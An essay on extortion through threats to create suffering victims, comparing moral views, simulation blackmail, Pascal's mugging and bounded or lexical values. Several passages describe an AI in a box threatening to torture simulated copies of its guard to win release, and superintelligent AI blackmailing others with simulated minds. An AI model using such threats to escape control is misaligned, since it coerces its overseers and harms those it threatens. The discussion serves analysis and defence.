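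An AI that considered every bent paperclip an abomination would be vulnerable to the same kind of threat from anyone with wire to bend. A later forum discussion gave an even less sympathetic example, an agent that objects to heaps containing a non-prime number of pebbles. Aliens could build such heaps on their own planet and send it pictures.

The comparison with hostages is less convincing as a measure of how much worse off the humane AI is because, as one reply pointed out, the two AIs' utilities have no common unit. Baumann's ratio of harm to cost has the same problem. Dai's argument does identify a difference that needs no common unit. The paperclip maximizer can lose only the paperclips it has or would otherwise have got, whereas the humane AI can lose more than everything it has, because others can create things it considers worse than nothing.

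### Which values create the exposure

A threatener can make a created-victim threat against any agent who thinks adding a certain thing makes the world worse and who cares about this even when it happens on the threatener's own territory. The threat is practical only if the threatener can produce that thing using few resources. Suffering is an obvious candidate, but other things could also qualify.

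Classical utilitarians meet both conditions, because a life of nothing but torture lowers total welfare. A threatener who can create such lives has leverage over classical utilitarians for the same reason it has leverage over people with suffering-focused views.

In marginal cases, a suffering-focused agent has more to fear than a classical utilitarian from what others might create, and less from what they might destroy. Suppose a threatener proposes to create a billion people who will have some bad days but whose lives will be happy overall. A classical utilitarian would welcome them, while someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering might pay to prevent their creation. A threat to prevent a billion happy lives would worry the classical utilitarian but not an agent that cares only about suffering.

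An agent that values pleasure but disvalues nothing is immune to threats to create new victims. A threatener would have to destroy existing pleasure or prevent pleasure that would otherwise exist. But the same values make the agent indifferent to torture, except when it replaces something pleasant.

Person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, are harder to classify. On a strict version, creating a miserable person harms nobody, because that person would not otherwise have existed and so is not worse off. Many people who hold person-affecting views reject this conclusion. They think there is no moral reason to create happy people but a strong one not to create miserable people, so they are vulnerable to threats to create miserable people. Even the strict version offers limited protection, because a threatener could first create people with tolerable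 lives and then threaten to torture them. Those people would already exist, so torture would make them worse off.

| Values | Can a threatener make things worse by adding to its own territory? |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Yes, with lives that contain more suffering than happiness |
| Suffering-focused | Yes, and on some versions even with lives that are happy overall |
| Pleasure good, nothing bad | No |
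| Person-affecting, but miserable lives count as bad | Yes |
| Strictly person-affecting | Only by creating people first and threatening them afterwards |
| Self-regarding | Only if the target might be one of the victims |
| Paperclips good, nothing bad | No |
| Paperclips good, bent paperclips bad | Yes |

Suffering-focused views are therefore not the only ones exposed to such threats. Most people would be exposed if they thought the victims were real, since few believe it doesn't matter whether a newly created person is tortured. Someone who thinks that every desecrated holy image makes the world worse is also exposed, because a threatener with paper and ink could make new images to desecrate.

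A floor on how bad things can get limits the damage but doesn't stop an agent from being especially vulnerable to extortion. If the agent's values have no ceiling, a threatener can also wait until things are going very well and then threaten to take everything away, which would be a large loss even if the floor is fairly comfortable.

### The cost of a victim

The exposure matters more if victims are easy to create. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* says that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, and that hardware has become far cheaper relative to its performance. If some programs can suffer, a threatener could soon make a million copies of one victim.

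In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer, and remarks that a superintelligent AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail others. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks*, list such blackmail among several reasons an AI might create minds that suffer. An AI might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth or simulate people to study human psychology, but suffering caused for such reasons would not be extortion.

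A short story posted on LessWrong in 2011 gives an extreme example of victims who are easy to create. General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him to report that 2,376 aliens have landed, black spheres two inches across that sit in the sun and compute. The aliens intercepted the data of some people who had copied their own brains into a computer a few years earlier. They have made a trillion copies of these people and will go on torturing them until humanity marches all ten billion of its citizens into death camps. Fred calculates that humanity should surrender, because there are 100 tortured copies for every citizen and the torture is much worse than death, but Thud fires him and goes back to sleep.

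The aliens have no weapons and have not damaged anything on Earth. When Thud picks up an alien, it turns to sand in his hand. The aliens have leverage over Fred only because he cares about the copies, and an analyst later suggests that he change this preference. Thud doesn't care about the copies, so the threat isn't a problem for him.

The aliens could create the same dilemma without simulation, though simulation makes it easier. A reader of the story proposed a version in which the aliens kidnap 90 per cent of humanity and use them to extort the other 10 per cent. Another imagined the aliens threatening to exterminate the people of China, which would again trouble Fred but not someone who didn't care about them.

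Fred's calculation also leaves out the value of humanity's future, on which altruists would disagree. If that future would be long and happy, a classical utilitarian might refuse to surrender because it would mean losing trillions of lives. Someone who cared only about suffering would not count those lives as a loss. The threat would give both of them a reason to surrender, but the classical utilitarian may place much more value on what the aliens demand.

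### When the target might be one of the victims

Armstrong's puzzle contains a second threat, aimed at self-regarding agents, who seem safe from threats to create new victims because they can ignore strangers, however many there are. The AI adds that it will put the copies in the situation the guard was in five minutes ago, reproduce his experiences since then, and torture only those who refuse to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

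In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga examines an earlier version of this threat. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, but Elga thinks he should surrender anyway, because he should be only 50 per cent confident that he isn't Dup.

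To justify this number, Elga describes a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al and his duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. According to Elga, Al's confidence in heads should be 10 per cent in each of three situations:

- He has just woken up.
- He has learned that he is Al.
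- He has learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second and third claims imply that "tails and Al" is exactly as likely as "tails and duplicate". Tails has a probability of 90 per cent, so each has a probability of 45 per cent. By the second claim, "heads and Al" must be a ninth as likely as "tails and Al", so its probability is 5 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

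The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knew in advance that somebody would wake up feeling just like this, so waking up gives him no evidence about the coin. Some critics who accept Elga's conclusion think this step is circular, because it is justified only if Al is already equally confident in being either person. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) rejects the principle itself. It argues that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that the odds are even, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

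These objections may not help Dr. Evil much, because the threat can work even if he is less than 50 per cent confident that he is Dup. If he fears torture enough, he will give in at 5 per cent. To ignore the message safely, he would need a reason to be almost certain that he is the original. His memories of being Dr. Evil can't provide one, because Dup has them too.

Elga points out, however, that Dr. Evil could have prepared a defence by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all having his experiences and all facing torture if they surrender. With 300 such brains and one Dup, 302 beings would read the message. If they all surrendered, 300 of them would be tortured, compared with only one if they all refused. The force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could then make millions. Elga admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of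 the Earth could depend on this "brain race".

Self-regarding agents can therefore be threatened with created victims, but it is much harder to do. The threatener needs a copy so accurate that the target can't tell whether they are the original or the copy. Several readers of Armstrong's puzzle doubted that an AI could build one from a few conversations through a text terminal. A selfish person could guard against the threat by never letting anyone scan their brain. Fred was never scanned, but this did not protect him, because the aliens needed only some careless strangers who had been.

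### Whether to believe the threat

All three thought experiments remove the target's best reason to doubt the threat. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends misleading messages. Armstrong considers a case in which the AI's design guarantees that it is trustworthy. Fred's side knows from analysing the spheres and the aliens' engineering diagrams that the torture is real. A real target would have to establish for itself that the victims exist, that they can suffer, that the threatener will hurt them if the target refuses, and that complying will make a difference.

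Suppose the altruist with 100 units thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the threatener can create the victims, a 50 per cent chance that such beings can suffer and a 40 per cent chance that the threatener will follow through. Multiplying these gives the 10 per cent used earlier, assuming that payment would remove the danger completely. Halving any one of these probabilities would halve the most the altruist would pay. The threatener could make up for this by threatening to create twice as many victims, if the larger threat were equally believable.

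Videos like those the aliens sent would prove little, since anyone able to simulate people could presumably fake a video. Inspecting the threatener's computers might show which programs it was running, but not whether they were conscious, since there is no agreed test for consciousness. A threatener that expects the target to take its word has no reason to create anyone.

The target might also prefer not to check whether the opponent has committed to the threat. Dai asked why anyone would do the work of verifying an opponent's commitment if they would be better off when the opponent couldn't make one. Someone replied that the opponent might have committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refused to check. But the target would have to check to discover this. Refusing to check is easier for a selfish target than for an altruistic one, which might be able to rescue the victims and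 so has a reason to find out whether they exist, even if it never intends to give in.

Ellsberg doubted whether anyone would carry out a threat after a refusal if doing so left them worse off. This doubt has less force when creating victims takes few resources. If a threatener needs 1 unit of resources to create them and demands 50, the threat is worthwhile even if the chance that the target gives in is only about 2 per cent, and a little spite might be enough to make the threatener follow through.

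Threateners usually carry out threats to convince future targets that they are serious. This works only if those targets can find out that the threat was carried out. Someone who secretly tortures a million simulated people gains no more of a reputation than someone who merely claims to have done so. Threats that nobody can verify are therefore more likely to be bluffs. Altruists might lose resources to them, but there would be less suffering than the threats suggest. Better verification would make bluffing harder and give threateners a stronger reason to create real victims.

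The target also can't easily confirm that giving in prevented the threatened harm. A kidnapper who returns a hostage no longer has the hostage, but someone who deletes a simulated person may have kept a copy. Readers of the alien story asked why the aliens would stop once humanity had surrendered. After everyone had marched into the death camps, nobody would be left to check whether the aliens had stopped.

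### Why not threaten something simpler?

One argument for discussing these threats openly is that hardly anyone would give in to them. A president who was told that 10^50 simulated beings would suffer for a billion years would think the caller was mad and ignore the threat. The president would take a threat to one identifiable American more seriously, because that person's fate could affect the next election. Even a philosopher who worries about simulated beings could probably be threatened through their family, career or physical safety, and anyone willing to torture simulated people would presumably be willing to make those threats too.

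Threats to create new victims are likely to be rare against people today, because most people can easily tell whether someone has hurt them or their family, but few would believe that simulated victims exist. The much older threat of eternal torment after death is also unverifiable and has influenced many people, but it usually concerns the listener's own suffering.

The argument is weaker when the threatener can't reach anything the target owns. Against a well-defended government, or an AI with no family and no body, it may have few simpler options than threatening to create victims. Thud's aliens were too weak to attack by force, and a distant civilisation might only be able to send messages. Created-victim threats are most useful in these cases, where a target that cared only about itself would be safest.

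Threateners could also create victims without simulations. The rival in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example could breed animals to mistreat them. The animal lover could visit the farm and would have little doubt that the animals were suffering, but the rival would have to pay for land, feed and labour. Simulating a million victims might cost much less than raising a million pigs, but the threatener would find it harder to prove that the simulated victims existed.

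## How the weight given to suffering changes what is at stake

How much a target would give up to prevent suffering depends both on the weight it gives suffering and on what else it could do with its resources. For many targets, the second factor cancels out any extra weight on suffering, so those that give suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness would not give up a hundred times as much to prevent it.

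Suppose a threatener can create victims and will certainly cause 30 units of suffering if the target refuses to concede. Conceding would halve that probability, preventing 15 units on average. The largest concession the target would make is those 15 units divided by what it could achieve with one unit of resources in their best other use.

A target that could prevent 5 units of suffering elsewhere with each unit of resources would hand over at most 15 / 5 = 3 units of resources. If the threatener demanded more, the target would prevent more suffering by refusing and helping other victims. A target that could instead produce 20 units of happiness with each unit of resources, and weighs happiness and suffering equally, would hand over at most 15 / 20 = 0.75 units.

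Now suppose every target has both options, and let w be the number of units of happiness that would make up for one unit of suffering. The largest acceptable concession is 15w divided by the larger of 20 and 5w.

| Weight on suffering (w) | Best alternative use of resources | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creating happiness | 0.75 |
| 2 | Creating happiness | 1.5 |
| 4 | Either | 3 |
| 100 | Preventing suffering | 3 |
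| 1,000 | Preventing suffering | 3 |

Below w = 4, a target that cares more about suffering concedes more, because it gives up happiness to prevent something it considers worse. Above w = 4, it would otherwise use its resources to prevent suffering, so each unit it concedes results in 5 more units of suffering elsewhere. Raising w further increases the importance of the threatened suffering and the suffering elsewhere by the same factor, so the concession stays at 3.

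The limit is higher if there is little other suffering to prevent. If a unit of resources could prevent only 0.05 units of suffering, a target with w = 100 would pay up to 75 units, and one with w = 400 or more would pay up to 300. Suffering-focused agents might therefore be easier to extort in a rich and peaceful future than they are now, when they have many other victims to help.

### When a payment leads to more threats

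These figures assume that the threatener does no harm with the payment. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Baumann warns that a malicious agent might become more powerful by collecting resources through extortion. A target that cares more about suffering therefore has a stronger reason to avoid funding new threats, as well as a stronger reason to pay. Suppose that each unit the target pays leads to 5 more units of suffering on average, because the threatener spends some of it on new threats. The suffering-focused target now causes or fails to prevent 10 units of suffering with each unit it pays, so its largest concession falls by half, from 3 to 1.5. The target that weighs happiness and suffering equally loses 25 units of value per unit paid instead of 20, so its largest concession falls by a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.6.

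Giving in may also encourage other threateners, even if the payment is small. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that conceding to a demand for $10,000 could therefore cost far more than $10,000. If a concession prevented 15 units of suffering but led others to cause 15 more, neither target would have any reason to give in, even with a higher w.

### What an executed threat costs

A target's weight on suffering matters more when threateners carry out their threats. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. It uses 99 of them well, and each adds 1 unit of value. Threateners use the last one to cause as much suffering as they can, which subtracts w. The net value is 99 − w:

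- At w = 1, it is 98.
- At w = 99, it is zero, so the future is no better than an empty one.
- At w = 1,000, it is −901.

This example is adapted from a footnote in the Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, who offer the 1 per cent as an illustration and do not estimate what share of the future's resources would go to executed threats. The future is worth nothing if that share is 1 / (1 + w), which is half at w = 1 but only about a tenth of 1 per cent at w = 1,000. Classical utilitarians would lose half the value of the future if a quarter of all resources went to executed threats (75 − 25 = 50).

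Even a small chance that threats are carried out could matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody carries out any threats, and a 10 per cent chance that threateners use 1 per cent of all resources to carry them out. At w = 1,000, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−901) = −0.1, so the possible harm from threats cancels out the expected value of the outcome without them. At w = 1, the expected value is 99.8.

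A higher w doesn't necessarily make the same suffering a greater loss. The example fixes the value of happiness and makes suffering worse as w rises, but one could instead fix the badness of suffering and make happiness less valuable. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering, plausibly agree on how bad suffering is. If so, an executed threat is equally bad for both, but only the utilitarian counts happiness as offsetting it. On either scale, the future becomes worse than nothing when w exceeds 99.

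The example also optimistically assumes that people use the other 99 units as well as possible. In a summary for Forethought, MacAskill guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. If those 99 units produced only a tenth of their potential value, they would add 9.9, and carrying out the threats would make the future worse than nothing once w passed 9.9. Even at w = 1, the threats would remove 11 per cent of the future's value rather than 2 per cent. Threateners might use their resources much more efficiently than everyone else, because they would be trying to cause the worst possible outcome, while few other people would be trying to bring about the best one.

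### What the weight measures

In the 100-unit example, w combines a moral judgement with an empirical one. A unit of resources spent producing suffering might outweigh many units spent producing happiness because suffering matters more, or because it takes fewer resources to produce. If threateners could produce 100 times as much suffering as others could produce happiness with the same resources, w would be 100 for someone who gave equal weight to suffering and happiness. A classical utilitarian could then be as exposed to threats being carried out as someone with a suffering-focused view.

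Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that pleasure and pain should be equally energy-efficient, meaning that a computer designed to produce as much pleasure as possible would produce as many units per joule as one designed to produce pain. Simon Knutsson (2017) replied that it is unclear what these units are. He compared the claim to asking whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. One proposal is to define a unit as the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain. But a machine that produced as many such differences as possible might not seem to be suffering very badly.

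Knutsson added that even if the finished machines were equally efficient, the one that produced pain might be easier to design. He also pointed out that two utilitarians who disagree about how much machine-made pain to accept in exchange for machine-made pleasure may disagree about morality or only about engineering. The exact values of w in these examples therefore only illustrate how the stakes change with the weight, since no one knows how to measure the weight for a real moral view.

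### Adding goods and bads together or separately

One might hope to avoid these large losses by adopting a bounded view. Whether this works depends partly on how the view combines good and bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods:

- Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit to the result.
- Separate aggregation applies one limit to the goods and another to the bads, and then adds the two results.

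Suppose n solar systems full of flourishing people are worth n / (1 + n). One is worth 0.5, ten are worth about 0.91, and no number is worth more than 1. Suppose also that n solar systems full of suffering are worth −n / (1 + n), so one is worth −0.5. If an agent has ten good solar systems and a threatener fills another with suffering, the total value depends on how the good and bad are combined. On joint aggregation, the bad solar system cancels one good one, and the value falls from 0.91 to 0.90. On separate aggregation, the bad solar system's −0.5 is added to the value of the ten good ones, and the total falls from 0.91 to 0.41.

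The method of aggregation also makes a large difference to how much an agent would concede. Suppose the threatener has a 50 per cent chance of carrying out the threat if the agent refuses, and no chance if it gives in. An agent with linear values would then give up half a solar system, and a joint aggregator about 0.52. A separate aggregator would give up about 8.1 of its ten, even though it weighs goods and bads equally, because its later solar systems add very little value while the first solar system of suffering counts heavily.

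Forethought applies this to the reachable universe, which contains about 10^22 stars. Suppose a wonderful civilisation confined to our solar system would be at least halfway to the upper limit on value. If the disvalue of bad things has a matching limit, a civilisation that fills one star system with suffering and all the others with good things achieves less than half of the value it could have had. On this view, a threatener would need only one star system in 10^22 to do this much damage.

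Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless think separate aggregation is more natural. Joint aggregation oddly implies that a tiny change can turn a worthless future into a wonderful one. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out some larger number of flourishing galaxies, adding one happy solar system could make the whole future more than half as good as the best possible one.

### How executed threats affect different views

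In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use these distinctions to ask under which moral views we could still expect a "mostly-great" future. A future is mostly-great if it is more than half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve, where extinction has a value of zero. They assume that groups with different values can trade and that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

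| Upper limit on value? | How goods and bads combine | Further condition | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | Bads do not weigh heavily | Mostly-great future likely |
| Yes | Jointly | Bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |
| Yes | Separately | Lower limit at least as large as the upper one | Net value of zero at most |
| Yes | Separately | No lower limit, or one much larger than the upper one | Probably worse than nothing |
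| No | Either | Bads do not weigh heavily | Uncertain, and often unlikely |
| No | Either | Bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |

With joint aggregation and equal weights, a civilisation can make up for some suffering by creating more good things. It has resources to spare for this because it can approach the upper limit on value without using all its resources. If bads weigh much more heavily than goods, it may not be able to create enough good things to compensate.

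When goods and bads are aggregated separately, a large civilisation comes close to the upper limit on goods, and even a small share of its resources, if used to produce bads, is enough to bring it close to the lower limit. If the two limits are the same size, the goods and bads roughly cancel out. If bads have no lower limit, more suffering keeps making the future worse after more happiness has almost stopped making it better.

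If bads do not weigh heavily, executed threats on 1 per cent of resources would reduce the future's value by only about 2 per cent on views with no upper limit. But on these views a good future still requires most of the universe's resources to go to one particular use, and other groups will want those resources for something else. Trade could solve this if the same resources could satisfy several groups at once, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is unlikely when all the groups have linear values. If bads do weigh heavily, executed threats cause a large loss in addition to the loss from resources going to other uses.

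Even views that weigh goods and bads equally are badly exposed if they aggregate them separately, so the classification does not single out suffering-focused views. The only clearly safe combination in the table is an upper limit, joint aggregation and no heavy weight on bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a narrow and rather implausible kind of view. Its limit must also apply to the difference humanity makes rather than to the value of the whole universe. Otherwise, humanity's contribution would be so small compared with everything else that the view would be almost linear in practice.

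By their analysis, if someone could prevent these threats, only the linear views would still fall short of a mostly-great future. Threats therefore determine whether bounded views that aggregate goods and bads separately, or weigh bads heavily, reach such a future. Linear views that weigh bads heavily also lose a great deal to threats, but they would probably miss out on most of the possible value even without them. A linear view that weighs goods and bads equally is much less exposed to executed threats than to competition for resources, which is evidence against resource-linear values being especially vulnerable to such threats.

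### Limiting how bad things can get

If there is a lower limit on how bad an outcome can be, a threatener can gain only so much by making a threat worse. In an illustrative table, Forethought assigns the best realistic future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. The worst realistic future is worth −1 on a view with both an upper and a lower limit, and −10,000 on a view with only an upper limit. Suppose someone expects the best future, but refusing a demand would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst one. With the lower limit, the expected loss from refusing is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so they would give up at most 0.2 per cent of the future's value. Without the lower limit, the expected loss is about 10, so they would rather accept extinction than refuse.

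Armstrong proposed reducing the size of threats by cutting off an agent's utility function below a certain level. If that level were lower than anything likely to happen without a deliberate attempt to cause harm, the cut-off would rarely affect the agent's other decisions. Threateners would also gain nothing by planning anything worse than the cut-off. But if they carried out something worse anyway, the cut-off would not reduce their victims' suffering.

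Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful lower limit implausible because of what it implies when things are already very bad. In a world full of suffering with nothing good in it, separate aggregation could make it right to add any amount of suffering for a little happiness, because the extra suffering would hardly count. Joint aggregation could make it right to take a 50–50 gamble between vastly more suffering and enough happiness to make up for the existing suffering. These results would be especially hard to accept for anyone who holds a suffering-focused view because they think more suffering is always worse.

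*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, considers a similar limit for early AI systems. It warns that if an AI had a complete description of human values and could be extorted, the worst outcome in that description would be the most effective threat against it. One suggestion is that the AI's trainers give death and all fates worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AI does not learn to tell them apart. A commenter objected that such an AI would be indifferent between human extinction and something much worse. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

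## Absolute priorities and threats with tiny probabilities

A threatener can make up for being doubted by threatening to harm more victims. In principle, then, someone with no weapon, no victims and almost no credibility could extort a target just by naming a large enough number of victims. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging".

### The mugger's arithmetic

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger in a dark alley threatens to shoot Pascal unless he hands over his wallet, but has forgotten to bring a gun. He then promises that if Pascal gives him the wallet, he will return tomorrow with twice the money, or ten times as much. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the 10 livres in the wallet. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to bring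 him 20,000 livres than 100.

The mugger's next attempt works. Pascal values every happy day of life equally, without limit, and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. The argument then has four steps:

1. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion (10^15).
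2. He thinks the chance that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise, however generous, is one in 10 quadrillion (10^16).
3. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair price for it.
4. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. This gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 days for the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

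If Pascal makes a mistake, it is probably in the second step. When the mugger offered money, Pascal thought him less likely to deliver as the promise grew, but when the mugger offers magic, Pascal commits to one probability for all promises before hearing the number. The mugger can then choose a number large enough to outweigh that probability.

This mugger is offering a trade, so a person who refused all extortion could still lose the wallet. A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, contrasts the dialogue with an earlier version in which the mugger threatens to simulate and torture people. Suppose Bostrom's mugger instead threatens to cause N days of agony unless Pascal pays. If a day of agony is as bad as a happy day is good, and paying removes the danger, then refusing is as bad on average as losing N / 10^16 happy days. Pascal would give up as many as 100 happy days to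 avert a threat of 10^18 days of agony, and as many as 10,000 to avert a threat of 10^20 days.

In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger appeals to Pascal's interest in his own happy days. An agent therefore doesn't need to be altruistic, or especially concerned about suffering, to be vulnerable to this argument. A target who gave suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness would give in when the mugger named a number 1,000 times smaller, but the mugger can effortlessly add three zeros.

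### Where a bounded target stops paying

Suppose another target's values have a floor. For this target, N days of agony are as bad as losing 1,000,000 × N / (N + 1,000,000) happy days. Each of the first few days of agony is almost as bad as losing one happy day, but no amount of agony is as bad as losing a million happy days. The table shows how many days of agony a mugger would have to threaten to get a wallet worth one happy day.

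| Chance that paying prevents the agony | Linear target | Bounded target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 111,111 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | No number is enough |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | No number is enough |

In general, a target that can lose at most B will refuse to give up c when the probability of the threat being carried out is c / B or lower. The mugger can lower this threshold by asking for less, but at a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, the bounded target would give up at most a ten-billionth of the wallet.

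A bound offers little protection if it is too large. A target whose losses are capped at 10^20 happy days would still hand its wallet to the man from the Seventh Dimension. A resource-linear agent would be bounded in practice if it were certain that nobody could affect more than the reachable universe. The mugger claims powers that known physics rules out, so the agent is exposed only if it gives such claims some credence.

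### Unbounded value, lexical priority and fanaticism

Unbounded value and lexical priority both concern the ranking of outcomes. Lexical priority means that some bads, such as extreme suffering, outweigh any amount of lesser bads, such as headaches. Fanaticism concerns choices under uncertainty, and means that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough good or bad can decide a choice. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states fanaticism for both good and bad outcomes. In the version for bad outcomes, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

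Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call almost the same property "recklessness". They show that an agent who maximises expected value is reckless about gains exactly when value has no upper limit, and about losses exactly when it has no lower limit. If there is no lower limit, then for any loss and any probability p, there is a harm more than 1/p times as bad as the loss, so a chance p of that harm is worse than the certain loss.

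Under other ways of dealing with risk, an agent can think there is no limit to how bad suffering can get and still ignore all probabilities below one in a billion. But being more cautious about risk isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, replaces each probability with a weight that may be larger or smaller. As long as the weight is above zero, a mugger can make up for a small one by threatening a larger harm.

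Lexical priority doesn't imply fanaticism either. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) mentions a view on which the first person's headache counts for 1, the second person's for 1/2, the third's for 1/4 and so on, while a death counts for 2. No number of headaches is as bad as a death, because their total never reaches 2. But an agent who held this view and maximised expected value would accept a headache to prevent a death only if the chance of the death were above 50 per cent. Such an agent would be very hard to mug, but would also let someone face a 40 per cent risk of death to spare someone else a headache. Smith's own objection is that the view values some people's wellbeing more than others'.

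### What a strict lexical view would concede

A stricter version compares options by their effects on extreme suffering and considers everything else only to break ties. Smith represents such views with pairs of numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary. For this view, the first number can be the expected number of cases of extreme suffering, and the second can be the loss of lesser goods.

Suppose the mugger threatens to inflict extreme suffering on one person, and the target thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that he can and will do so. Refusing has the pair (10^-16, 0). If paying would remove the danger, it has the pair (0, c), where c is whatever the mugger demands. The target prefers to pay because paying has the lower first number, even if c includes every comfort the target will ever enjoy. The mugger needs to threaten only one victim, and becoming more sceptical doesn't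 help the target unless its estimate falls to zero.

One could instead try to capture lexical priority by treating extreme suffering as infinitely bad, but this removes any reason to prefer a small risk of it to a large one. Smith describes a doctor choosing among three drugs that would cure a fatal disease but might themselves kill the patient, with probabilities of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and almost zero. If death is infinitely bad, so is any chance of it, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest drug. Similarly, if the mugger might carry out his threat even after being paid, both paying and refusing are infinitely bad. The target has no reason to pay, but only because it treats the two risks as equally bad, however much they differ.

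Similar problems arose in debates about absolute moral prohibitions. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the example of a skier who is endangering several people's lives, perhaps unintentionally. They assumed that an absolutist would forbid killing the skier if the danger were unintentional, and asked what to do when nobody can be sure. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to all lexical views and identified three possible policies. Each has a different effect on extortion:

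- **Zero risk tolerance.** Any chance of the higher bad outweighs all lesser goods. The mugger can demand any lesser good. Huemer objects that this would make ordinary life impossible, because almost every action has some chance of doing almost anything.
- **Maximal risk tolerance.** The priority applies only when the higher bad is certain. The target can weigh the mugger's threat against other things, but since almost nothing is ever certain, the priority would hardly ever matter.
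- **A risk threshold.** The priority applies only above a certain probability. The target can dismiss the mugger but must concede any lesser good to a slightly more believable one.

The threshold also creates a problem when threats are combined. Suppose it is one in a million, and two strangers make separate threats, each with a probability of 0.6 in a million. The target may refuse either one alone, but refusing both carries a total risk of about 1.2 in a million, which is over the threshold. Whether it may refuse both depends on whether it treats the refusals as one decision or two, and the strangers could influence this by presenting their demands together.

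Huemer considers applying the threshold to a whole series of actions. He imagines a court that convicts people only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold. After millions of trials, the court's total risk of having convicted an innocent person would almost certainly exceed the threshold, so a threshold applied this way would prohibit nearly any criminal justice system. A target that counted every threat it had ever ignored would face a similar problem. A thousand independent threats, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, would bring it to the threshold. A thousand letters from the same crank would add up to less, because they are probably all false for the same reason.

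Huemer's preferred solution is to give the higher reason a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p that it applies has weight p × W. A target that did this would no longer give up everything for a tiny reduction in risk, but it would still be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging if its values had no lower limit.

### Counting the risk on both sides

A defender of strict lexical priority can reply that the comparison above was unrealistic, because it assumed that paying would reduce the risk of extreme suffering to zero. In practice, every option carries some such risk, including paying. The target should therefore concede only if doing so lowers the total risk, after allowing for other uses of the resources and for any threats the payment encourages.

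This greatly affects how large a threat would justify paying. Suppose that each unit of resources spent on pain relief prevents a thousandth of a case of extreme suffering on average. Paying one unit to the mugger prevents only 10^-16 cases if he threatens one person, so the target should refuse. The mugger would have to threaten more than 10 trillion people to get the unit. If paying him also had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading someone else to cause a case of extreme suffering, he would have to threaten more than 20 trillion.

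The mugger now has to name a large number after all, because the lexical target treats extreme suffering much as a linear target treats everything. The absolute priority of extreme suffering over lesser goods no longer affects how large the threat must be. *Saving Fanaticism*, by Kowalczyk, describes a view with this structure. The view ranks options by the lowest level of welfare that anyone might reach, then by the expected number of people at that level, and only then by what happens at higher levels. If every option has some chance of leading to the worst possible life, the ranking depends on the expected number of people who would live it.

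The defender's reply works only when the concession could otherwise be used to prevent extreme suffering. Suppose a threatener demands that a billion people give up music, and complying would not make extreme suffering more likely. The lexical target would then comply for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extreme suffering. A threatener who wants money would gain little from such a demand, but one who wants obedience or religious observance might gain a great deal. Concessions could also become larger in a future with very little extreme suffering left to prevent, as they do for targets that give suffering a large finite weight.

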